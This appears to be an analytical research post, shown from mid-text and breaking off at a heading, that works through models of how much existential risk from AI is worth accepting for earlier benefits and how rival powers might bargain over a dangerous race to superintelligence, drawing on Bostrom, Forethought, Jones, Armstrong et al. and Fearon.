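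The exact figure is slightly lower because, without the delay, AI might have killed the people who die during it. Let p be the risk if AI arrives now, q the risk if it arrives a year later, and m the share of people who die in that year. The expected share of people who survive is 1 − p without the delay and (1 − m)(1 − q) with it. The delay therefore saves lives if p − q is greater than m(1 − q). It has to lower the risk by 0.68 percentage points if the risk starts at 10 per cent, and by 0.38 points if the risk starts at 50 per cent.

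The calculation favors speed because it assumes AI would prevent all deaths, when it might cure only some diseases. If AI prevented half of all deaths, the break-even figure would halve. The figure changes much more if we count something other than present lives.

| What the person counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Present lives, if AI prevents all deaths | 0.75 points |
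| Years of life, if AI adds 20 years to each life | 0.25 points |
| Mostly her own young children | 0.02 to 0.1 points |
| Present lives and 40 billion future lives | 0.13 points |
| Present lives and 100 trillion future lives | 0.00006 points |

Counting years instead of lives makes little difference if AI ends ageing, because a person of 80 and a child of 8 would both lose centuries by dying before then. The choice matters more if AI adds only 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left. Someone who dies during the delay then misses 20 years, while someone killed by AI loses 60, so the break-even figure falls to a third of its value.

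The figures for children come from Logan Riggs, a commenter on Grace's essay. Young children rarely die in any given year, so parents who care mostly about their own children lose little by waiting. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, pointed out that a threshold near 1 per cent makes sense only if people not yet born don't count at all. The last two rows of the table use the earlier estimates of future lives from Thorstad's high-risk model and from Greaves and MacAskill. Barnett would not find these rows persuasive, because he expects AIs to replace the missing humans and counts the AIs' lives too.

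### The dispute over a year's delay

In the same discussion, several people guessed how much extra existential risk it would be worth taking to get advanced AI a year sooner.

| Who | Extra risk | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Nearer 1% than 0.1% | Common sense |
| Greenblatt | 0.1% | Common sense, and his own view all things considered |
| Oliver Habryka | About 0.01% | What society would endorse |
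| Greenblatt | 0.002% | His own view if waiting brings no other dangers |

Greenblatt's 0.002 per cent is about 1/375 of the break-even figure for present lives because he regards an existential catastrophe as far worse than the deaths it would cause. His 0.1 per cent is higher because waiting is dangerous too. He guesses that each year brings about a 1 per cent chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, that would leave worse governments in charge of developing AI. If such a shock raised the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 percentage points to that risk.

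Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, first read the 0.1 per cent as a direct trade of risk for a year of benefits. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government accepted it. Once Greenblatt explained that the figure included other dangers, Habryka agreed that it made sense. Greenblatt was less sure that governments would refuse such a trade, since they already accept large nuclear risks they could reduce. He also suspected people would treat adding 0.1 per cent to the risk very differently from failing to remove 0.1 per cent, though the effect on survival is the same.

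Barnett thought the main disagreement was about facts. He put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 per cent. He doubted that a year's pause would reduce it much, because safety researchers learn from systems that people are developing and using. Greenblatt thought a two-year pause might halve the risk of an AI takeover if it came once AIs could do all the safety work themselves.

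If Greenblatt is right about the pause, Barnett should probably support it. Halving a 4 per cent risk removes 2 percentage points, while ordinary deaths over two years amount to about 1.5 per cent of humanity. Over a five-year pause with the same effect, ordinary deaths would reach about 3.75 per cent, so someone who counts only present lives should refuse it. Someone who requires a risk reduction of only 0.1 points per year of delay should still accept it. The difference between these two people's values therefore matters more for a long pause than for a short one.

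### What spending, debt and birth rates reveal

Barnett bases his guess about common sense on his reading of health spending, public debt and falling birth rates. Greenblatt objected that societies neglect ageing too. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine is for older people, and that anti-smoking campaigns slow the damage of ageing even though they don't mention ageing. He predicted that people would pay large sums for an anti-ageing treatment that worked. Greenblatt partly agreed, but still thought that people care much more about the deaths of children and younger adults than about living to 130.

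Health spending is also hard to compare with spending on existential risk. A heart operation saves the patient who pays for it, but preventing extinction protects everyone, whoever pays. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, so a $1,000 donation would lower the donor's risk by one in 100 billion. She wouldn't buy that for her own safety however much she valued her life. Governments could solve this problem by taxing everyone, so their low spending is better evidence. But it may show only that they don't believe in the danger.

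Debt and birth rates are even weaker evidence. A government may borrow because it expects the next generation to be richer. A couple may have one child instead of three to give that child more, and they can count on other people to keep humanity going.

Savings behavior doesn't give a clear answer either. According to a review that *The Paradox of Doom* cites, people in experiments discount the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, while models of whole economies typically use about 5 per cent. A benefit ten years away counts one-seventeenth as much as a present one at the higher rate and about three-fifths as much at the lower rate.

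*The Paradox of Doom* also offers a reason why people who believe in the danger might still spend little on reducing it. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, there is a 95 per cent chance that someone will be alive in 50 years to enjoy a project's benefits. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the chance is only 36 per cent, so long-term projects look less attractive, including projects to make humanity safer. The paper makes an exception for people who believe that the project itself will lower the risk, which is a large exception because few people would pay for a safety project that they expected to fail.

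Habryka and Bostrom have argued about what governments' behavior shows. Habryka pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they spend far more on the comfort of living citizens and may leave later generations worse off through debt. Both could be right, since a government can give future people much less weight than present ones and still consider extinction far worse than the deaths it would cause.

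Greenblatt also argued that if defence spending reveals what societies value, they seem to highly value keeping their present governments in power, and so should want to prevent an AI takeover even if it killed nobody. But armies protect lives as well as governments, so we can't tell from defence budgets how much people would pay for control alone.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

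In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people alive now, who have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

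If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 if it is launched and they survive, launching now gives them more expected years than never launching whenever 1,400 × (1 − p) is greater than 40, where p is the risk of annihilation. They should therefore accept any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

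The 97 per cent figure does not apply if people can wait for safer AI. In a second model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The table lists some of the optimal waiting times Bostrom found, without discounting.

| Share of risk removed each year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
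| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Delaying the launch of AI is most worthwhile when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, AI is soon safe enough to launch, and if it improves very slowly, too many people die during the delay for too little gain in safety.

These waiting times are too short because the model overstates how many people die each year in the near term. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which leaves people 40 years on average but is more than three times the current rate. At 0.75 per cent, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. For a 50 per cent risk, it rises from 9 years to about 20. These longer delays are somewhat too long, since people alive today will die at a faster rate as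 they get older, but 0.75 per cent is much more accurate for a delay of a few years.

Adding a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year to the model gives little value to the distant centuries of life that AI might provide. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its level each year, this discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. But if life after AI would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon.

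Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. Most of his scenarios therefore favour a pause of a few months to a few years at that stage, and often faster development before it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his models do not support any particular policy, because a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

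The best launch time also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may die before a delay ends, while a healthy 20-year-old would probably survive it. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to those who are worst off would usually favour an earlier launch. Someone who thinks life is complete at about 70 would give more weight to the young and prefer a later launch. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might cure.

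### Objections from values and from control

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that besides years of healthy life, people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that children also want their parents to live, so concern for family might roughly cancel out, and that he had left the question of the world ending for another paper. Greenblatt's figures show that leaving it out makes a large difference.

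Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, and that it is worth working out what each part of a complicated morality implies. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that a government shouldn't rely on the 97 per cent figure if it cares about anything that view leaves out.

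Even people who care only about the living may reject a 97 per cent risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, though this gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Someone who considers 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of at most 50 per cent. Greenblatt guessed that, on a common-sense view, it would be better to delay AI indefinitely if AI would kill somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent of people on average and waiting could not reduce the danger.

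A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that if a few powerful people aligned AI to themselves, it might leave people alive but in inescapable servitude. Another commenter replied that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do all the work better. Rulers who enjoy dominating others would still have a reason to impose it. Suppose an AI that spares everyone is equally likely to give them 1,400 good years or 1,400 equally bad ones. The two possibilities cancel out, so launching the AI is worse than keeping the 40 years they already have, even with no risk of extinction. Who controls AI can therefore matter a great deal to someone who counts only people alive now.

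### Extra income and extra years

Much of the benefit in these calculations comes from longer lives. If AI mainly made people richer, the risk worth taking would depend on how quickly extra consumption loses value. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, examines this question. Economists represent the rate with a number, θ. If θ is 0, every extra dollar is worth the same. If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same. If θ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life.

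Suppose someone values a year of her present life at six times what she consumes in it. If her future consumption is c times today's, the value v of a future year is 6 + ln c when θ is 1, and 7 − 1/c when θ is 2. The largest one-off risk of death she should accept is 1 − 6/v.

| θ | Consumption rises tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 | 28% | 43% | 54% |
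| 2 | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

With θ at 2, a thousandfold rise in consumption justifies barely more risk than a tenfold rise. Jones writes that "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable". Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, quote this passage and find a similar pattern in their own models. In those models, a planner tolerates very little existential risk when θ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. If θ is 1 or less, the planner tolerates much more risk, and faster growth increases that tolerance.

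The value of extra years isn't capped in the same way if each year is worth as much as the last. If AI raised consumption tenfold and doubled a person's remaining years from 40 to 80, they should accept an extinction risk of up to about 57 per cent, even with θ at 2. A government that wants AI for cures therefore has a much better argument for taking risks than one that wants it for wealth, at least if its citizens are already comfortable.

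### Preventing catastrophe without delaying cures

Concern for present lives can also justify much more spending on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. Together, these give about a 17 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

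If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85 per cent per decade. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people gives each person a five-in-nine chance of dying, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley say this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

In their estimate, every AI catastrophe kills most people. But Ord's 10 per cent is for existential catastrophe, which need not kill anyone. If half of the AI catastrophes killed nobody, the risk to each American would be about 0.7 per cent, which is still high enough to support their argument. If the United States has 340 million people and values each life at $10 million, reducing a 1 per cent risk by a tenth would save 340,000 lives on average and justify spending up to $3.4 trillion.

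Shulman and Thornley think this kind of cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the value of future generations. They also think voters are much more likely to accept the cost-benefit approach, because it would not demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

Their conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's. Prototype vaccines and better laboratory security cost money, but they don't delay cures for cancer. Someone who counts only present lives can therefore support huge spending on them and still want superintelligence soon. A pause in AI development is harder for that person to justify, because people would die waiting for cures.

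### Taking risks with other people's lives

Whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a surgery patient, who chooses only for herself. David Patterson, another commenter on Grace's essay, imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that has a 10 per cent chance of killing her and a 50 per cent chance of letting her live to 200. The girl's mother would be furious, even though the drug would raise her daughter's life expectancy.

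Survey evidence suggests that people are more cautious with others' lives than with their own. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 300 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a life of being too ill to work and always lonely, which participants typically rated 2 out of 10. A medical treatment would improve it to about 4 out of 10 but might kill the patient. The median participant would take the treatment themselves at a 1 in 5 risk of death, but not at 1 in 2.

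Participants also considered a policy for a whole population living at this level, which would give most people the better life and kill the rest. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. The median participant accepted the policy if 1 in 100 people would die, but refused it if 1 in 10 would. At least a quarter refused it even at 1 in 100.

The median answer, 1 in 100 people alive today, amounts to accepting 82 million deaths for a moderate improvement in everyone else's life. But the lives in the question were very bad. Cooper and colleagues report that 94 per cent of people in the United Kingdom rate their own lives at 5 or higher, and people would probably accept fewer deaths to improve lives rated that high.

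The policy also differs from a gamble with extinction. If 1 in 100 people die under the policy, the rest are certain to survive. A 1 per cent risk of extinction has the same expected number of deaths but might leave nobody alive. Someone who counts only present deaths, and counts them equally, should find the two equally bad, but someone who also cares whether there are future generations could accept the policy and refuse the gamble.

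## When a guaranteed share is better than racing for everything

In Forethought's example of a race between the United States and China, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each tenfold increase in resources is worth one point to either power. The race is therefore worth 4p points to a power that wins with probability p, the same as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units.

At even odds this comes to 100 units, or 1 per cent of the total. The bargaining range, the set of splits that both powers prefer to the contest, therefore gives the United States between 1 and 99 per cent. If the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it wants at least 3,981 units, while China would accept 3. Both powers prefer an even split to the contest as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

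Forethought measures the gains from a deal by its surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units once each power has just enough to be indifferent between the deal and the race. The table gives the surplus as a percentage of the total. The logarithmic column has Forethought's figures, and the other columns show results from the same method under weaker assumptions. With square-root returns, four times the resources are worth twice as much.

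| Stronger side's chance of winning | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Every unit worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 49% | About 0 |
| 90% | 60% | 18% | About 0 |
| 95% | 37% | 9% | About 0 |
| 99% | 8.8% | 2% | About 0 |

If every unit is worth the same, the two powers, at even odds of winning a race, would together want 10,001 units to give it up, but the deal offers only 10,000. The extra unit is what the loser keeps after a race. Changing the odds doesn't help, because whatever one side gains in its chance of winning, the other loses.

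*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for a split on the grounds that a guaranteed 20 per cent of power is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. This is true only for a side with diminishing returns to power, and how much more the guarantee is worth depends on how quickly they diminish. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) finds a similar pattern when two kinds of agent can spend resources on each other's goals, with larger gains from trade under logarithmic than square-root returns.

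Logarithmic returns are a strong assumption. They imply that a government with a 92 per cent chance of controlling almost everything would give up that chance for a guaranteed half. With square-root returns, the stronger side would accept an even split only if its chance of winning was below about 70 per cent.

### Whether to agree early

The surplus is largest when the odds are even, so two equal rivals should agree before one pulls ahead. Forethought argues that rivals should agree early even if one is already ahead. Neither side can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because its estimate would already reflect that. But the surplus falls more when the odds become less even than it rises when they become more even by the same amount, so waiting lowers the expected surplus.

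Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning today. Next year both sides will learn whether its chance is really 70 or 90 per cent, with each equally likely. The surplus is 8,409 units today. Next year it will be 9,353 if the chance is 70 per cent and 6,016 if it is 90 per cent. The average is 7,685, so waiting reduces the expected surplus by 724 units.

The United States might still prefer to wait, because if the two sides always divide the surplus equally, it gets 5,789 units from a deal today and an average of 6,148 from a deal next year. Forethought argues that China can offer better terms now, and that both sides will then prefer the early deal.

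In the example, both powers can gain by agreeing now, but the gain is small. Next year's terms are uncertain and both powers dislike risk, so waiting is worth a guaranteed 6,091 units to the United States and 3,759 to China. Together that is 9,850 of the 10,000 units, which leaves about 150 to gain by agreeing now. The fall in surplus exaggerates how much the powers lose by waiting, because they will still have all 10,000 units to divide if they make a deal next year. They lose much more if waiting means they never make a deal.

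As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, the winner of a race to superintelligence has no incentive to share once it has won. The same is true within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should take over the government, but people who later realise they are likely to gain that power will resist limits on it.

*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by Bostrom, also recommends that rivals start collaborating before they know who will benefit most. It adds that this is difficult because few people recognise the project's importance at that stage.

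### Adding the risk of death

Nobody dies in Forethought's example. The extension below adds deaths. It is not part of Forethought's work, and its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

Let d be the chance that everyone dies if the two sides race, and d′ the chance that everyone dies if they make a deal. If everyone survives the race, a side wins full control with probability p. As before, full control is worth 1, no control is worth 0 and everyone's death is worth −w. The race is therefore worth (1 − d)p − dw to that side.

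A guaranteed share s is worth v(s), which runs from 0 for no share to 1 for everything. The deal is worth (1 − d′)v(s) − d′w. A side should accept the share if the deal is worth at least as much as the race, which gives the condition

v(s) ≥ [(1 − d)p − w(d − d′)] / (1 − d′).

Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a deal reduces this to 2 per cent. If w is 1, the race is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 to the leader. The deal is worth 0.98 × v(s) − 0.02, so the leader should accept any share for which v(s) is at least 0.64/0.98, or about 0.65. If every unit of power is worth the same, v(s) = s and the leader needs 65 per cent. If value grows with the square root of power, v(s) = √s and the leader needs 0.65², or about 43 per cent.

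The table gives the smallest share each side should accept. The logarithmic rows use Forethought's scale, on which a share of one ten-thousandth is worth 0.

| Side and value of power | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, every unit worth the same | 73% | 65% | 33% |
| Other side, every unit worth the same | 18% | 10% | 0 |
| Leader, square-root returns | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Other side, square-root returns | 3% | 1% | 0 |
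| Leader, logarithmic returns | 9% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Other side, logarithmic returns | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0 |

The two sides can agree even if every unit is worth the same and they consider death no worse than losing control (w = 0). The leader will accept a share of 73 per cent or more, and the other side will accept any deal that leaves the leader no more than 82 per cent. Under these assumptions, both sides gain from a deal only because the race might leave nobody alive to enjoy the prize.

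The bargaining range widens as w rises. When w is 1, the leader's share can be anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent, and when w is 5, it can be 33 per cent or more. The leader should accept an even split once w reaches about 2.9, or once w reaches about 0.3 with square-root returns.

A high w can come from having little to gain from control as well as from a great fear of death. If the leader of the stronger side in this example had a w of 9 because she expected the rival to govern almost as well as her own side, she should accept a deal that gave her side no power at all. If she expected the rival to govern so badly that her w was 0.11, she should hold out for 73 per cent.

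However, the weight on deaths matters only if a deal changes the chance of death. If the risk is 10 per cent with or without a deal, w drops out of the condition and the leader should want v(s) of at least 0.8, no matter how terrible it considers extinction. A government terrified of extinction might still see no reason to share power if it thought that superintelligence was equally dangerous whoever built it, or that two armed superpowers would be more likely to fight a war later.

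Some people would rather everyone died than live under a rival, so their w is negative. If w is −1 for both sides and each unit of the share is worth the same, the leader needs at least 82 per cent and the other side at least 27 per cent, so no split satisfies both. If value instead rises with the square root of the share, they need only about 67 and 7 per cent, so a split can satisfy both. Even people who would rather die than be conquered may therefore be able to share power, because a share can save them from being conquered.

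The formula covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. Suppose the race also brings a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills half of humanity, and that the leader cares only about present deaths and counts them equally. The war adds 0.05w to the expected loss from racing. If w is 1 and every unit is worth the same, the leader's minimum share falls from 65 to about 60 per cent. If the deal delayed cures, the resulting deaths would similarly raise the minimum share.

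### Whose goals have diminishing returns

These results depend heavily on whether the decision-makers have diminishing returns. They almost certainly do for personal comfort, since a leader can eat only so much. Likewise, a country that already has good hospitals gains less from building another.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites research by O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues comparing resource use and well-being across countries. They found that wealthy nations often gain little well-being from using more resources. This is good evidence about comfort, but not about what governments want. Wealthy nations still compete for territory, technology and influence, though they may do so partly for protection from each other.

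Self-government probably has sharply diminishing returns too. A nation needs enough power to run its own affairs and protect itself, and any more only lets it run other nations' affairs. Dill and colleagues' experiment is some evidence for this, because Ukrainians objected much more to a Russian-controlled government than to losing territory, but it doesn't show how much a great power would value control beyond its borders.

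An altruist who wants as many people as possible to live happily may value a second galaxy full of happy people as much as the first. The same could be true of someone who wants every planet to follow her religion. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought suggests that the returns on ideological preferences may diminish slowly or not at all.

Forethought finds little sign that the very rich turn to altruistic goals after satisfying their own needs. Billionaires could spend roughly $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, but they give away only around $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that amount. This suggests that greater wealth might not make people much more altruistic. Billionaires may still want more wealth, though, because even someone who neither spends nor donates a fortune may enjoy the power or status it brings.

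Returns to comfort may also diminish more slowly in the future. *Superintelligence 28* gives the example of resources that can buy more time, rather than entertainments one has no time for. A billionaire today has only one lifetime to enjoy what she buys. If more resources could buy her another thousand years, she might want them as much as she wanted her first million dollars.

Most governments probably have a mixture of goals. Suppose 90 per cent of what a government wants is safety and comfort for its citizens, which 0.1 per cent of future resources would provide. The other 10 per cent is an ideological goal, which each extra unit of resources advances equally. If we ignore deaths, a government with a 90 per cent chance of winning should accept a guaranteed share of little more than 0.1 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance it should want half, and with a 99 per cent chance, 90 per cent.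 A government with mixed goals should therefore accept a small share unless it is almost sure of winning.

Status is harder to share because only one side can have more power than the other. If that is all both sides want, a share below half is worth nothing and a share above half is worth as much as full control. In the example with deaths, the weaker side should accept second place only if its w is at least 2.25. Otherwise it should race, even though it will probably lose.

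Two groups whose goals have no diminishing returns may still gain from trade if they want different things, as the altruists and status-seekers do in Greenblatt's example. But Forethought thinks large gains are unlikely if both groups also give future benefits full weight and want to use the same resources in very particular ways. For example, two groups that worship different gods may find it harder to reach a deal than a religious group and a group that cares about the environment.

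People who want different things might do better by funding something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who each care most about creating simulations of themselves, but who also value a shared good, called consensium, a thousandth as much. If a million of them spend everything on consensium, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have funded alone. By each person's own standards, that is a thousand times better than if they had all spent everything on simulations.

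This argument is weaker for two great powers. If each controls half of all resources, pooling them gives each power only twice as much of the shared good as it could buy alone. So pooling is worthwhile only if each values the shared good more than half as much as what it would otherwise buy. Two governments with very different ideologies may not have such a good in common.

### How rivalry makes the race more dangerous

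So far the risk of death has been a fixed number. In practice, it may depend on how badly each side wants to win, because a side can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. When μ is low, teams differ little in capability, so cutting safety is an effective way to get ahead.

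A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

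If we treat the disaster as everyone's death and a rival's success as a complete loss of control, enmity (e) is another way to express the weight on deaths (w), with e = 1/(1 + w). Enmity is 1 when w is 0, 0.5 when w is 1 and 0.1 when w is 9. It is also the highest risk of everyone's death that a side should accept for full control if it would otherwise certainly lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If losing control of AI meant that everyone died, and officials expected to lose everything by falling behind, tolerating that risk would imply a w of at most 9.

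Suppose there are n teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the prize exists only if the AI is safe. But the team also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if this exceeds 1.

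The table applies the formulas to two teams with μ at 0.5. In the last column, each team knows both teams' capabilities.

| Weight on deaths (w) | Enmity (e) | Risk of disaster if capabilities are unknown | Risk if everyone knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0 | 30% |

Two teams may therefore run a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, even though each considers that outcome as bad as full control is good. With five teams instead of two, the risk at w = 1 rises from 50 to 80 per cent if no team knows the teams' capabilities. In the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know these capabilities, because a leader with a close rival can see that it has to cut safety to stay ahead.

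These risks are high because the model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Miles Brundage, whose views appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that safety and capability are so separate in practice. Customers may reward ethical companies, and people may prefer to work with systems they can trust. If so, a team can sometimes get ahead by being safer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler choice between racing and pausing to concentrate on safety. A state that pauses can still win. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The paper's cost of catastrophe equals w when the loser gets nothing.

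If the two states are equally capable and fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give three results:

- With w below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- With w between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- With w above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of uncertainty, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

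Guaranteeing the loser a share of power also makes pausing more attractive. Suppose the winner has to leave the loser a quarter of all power, every unit of power is worth the same, and uncertainty is at its original level. Two equal states will then be willing to pause together once w is about 0.5, compared with 1.6 without the guarantee. If the leader would have an 80 per cent chance of winning after a joint pause, the weaker state is harder to persuade, because a sprint is its best hope of catching up. It will join the pause only if its w is at least 3.1 without the guarantee, or 1.3 with it.

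Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and they cite expert statements, new government institutes and opinion polls. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This shows that people are worried, but not whether they have come to see a disaster as more likely or as worse compared with losing to China. Those are different changes in the model, though both favour a pause.

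### Deals with a clear leader

A share for others can also make a race between companies safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Firms that sign the clause promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and it takes effect only if every competitor signs. The winner then keeps less and the losers value some of the donations, so each firm has less to gain from winning and less reason to cut safety.

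In the main example, two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and μ is 2. If the firms don't yet know who is ahead, both should be willing to pledge the entire prize as long as they value donating the money about 60 per cent as much as keeping it. A firm that keeps none of the prize has nothing to gain by rushing, so in the model both firms choose complete safety, and each is better off than in a dangerous race.

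Bova and colleagues find that firms accept a wider range of clauses when the race is more dangerous, whether the danger comes from more competitors, closer capabilities or greater enmity. In the earlier calculation, greater enmity (a lower w) narrowed the bargaining range, but that calculation kept the risk of death at 10 per cent. If enmity also makes the sides cut safety, the risk rises, and they have more to gain from a deal.

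For example, suppose two equal sides have w at 0 and every unit is worth the same. If a deal lowers the risk of death from 10 to 2 per cent, each side should want at least 46 per cent. If their rivalry makes the risk 75 per cent, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and a deal would remove it, each should accept as little as 12.5 per cent. This assumes that both recognise the danger, and a government that thinks its own system is safe will demand the higher share.

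Bova and colleagues also find that firms are often more willing to accept a clause after they learn who is ahead. Suppose a leading firm with a close rival would choose a safety level of 0.6 without a clause. If it values what it donates 60 per cent as much as what it keeps, pledging 53 per cent of the prize is enough to make complete safety its best choice. The pledge makes the prize worth less to the firm, but complete safety removes the 40 per cent chance of losing everything, so its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79.

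Forethought and Bova and colleagues therefore seem to disagree about when to make a deal. In Forethought's example, a deal protects a side against losing, so a side that is certain to win doesn't need one. In the windfall model, even a certain winner can benefit from a deal, because its rivals would stop forcing it to take risks. In the earlier example with deaths, a leader that is certain to win if everyone survives should accept 92 per cent of power if w is 0, 84 per cent if w is 1 and 51 per cent if w is 5, even if every unit of power is worth the same.

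However, when there are many firms or enmity is very high, Bova and colleagues sometimes find more room for agreement before anyone knows who is ahead. They also advise against waiting, because it takes time to get every competitor to join a clause and safety research may need to start early.

The leader in a race to build superintelligence can have good reason to share power long after it has become likely to win, as long as the race is still dangerous and sharing would make it safer. Once the leader has built superintelligence safely, it no longer has to fear losing or being rushed. From then on, unless it cares about the other side, it will share only if an earlier agreement forces it to, and whether anyone can enforce such an agreement is a separate problem.

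## Why both sides can fear deaths and still fail to agree

In the worked example with deaths, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a deal reduces this to 2 per cent. Even if every unit of power is worth the same, some split of it suits both sides as long as neither would rather everyone died than lose control, but they may still end up racing.

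War presents the same puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, a state with a chance p of winning and a cost of war c should accept any share above p − c. Fearon measures the cost against what the state could gain, so c is high for a state that has little to gain from victory, even if war would do it little damage. The weight on deaths, w, is likewise measured against what a side could gain.

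Because war destroys lives and resources, rational states should nearly always have a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Fearon finds three reasons why they might fail to reach it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it. They may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide, though he finds this less convincing.

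### When racing seems no deadlier than a deal

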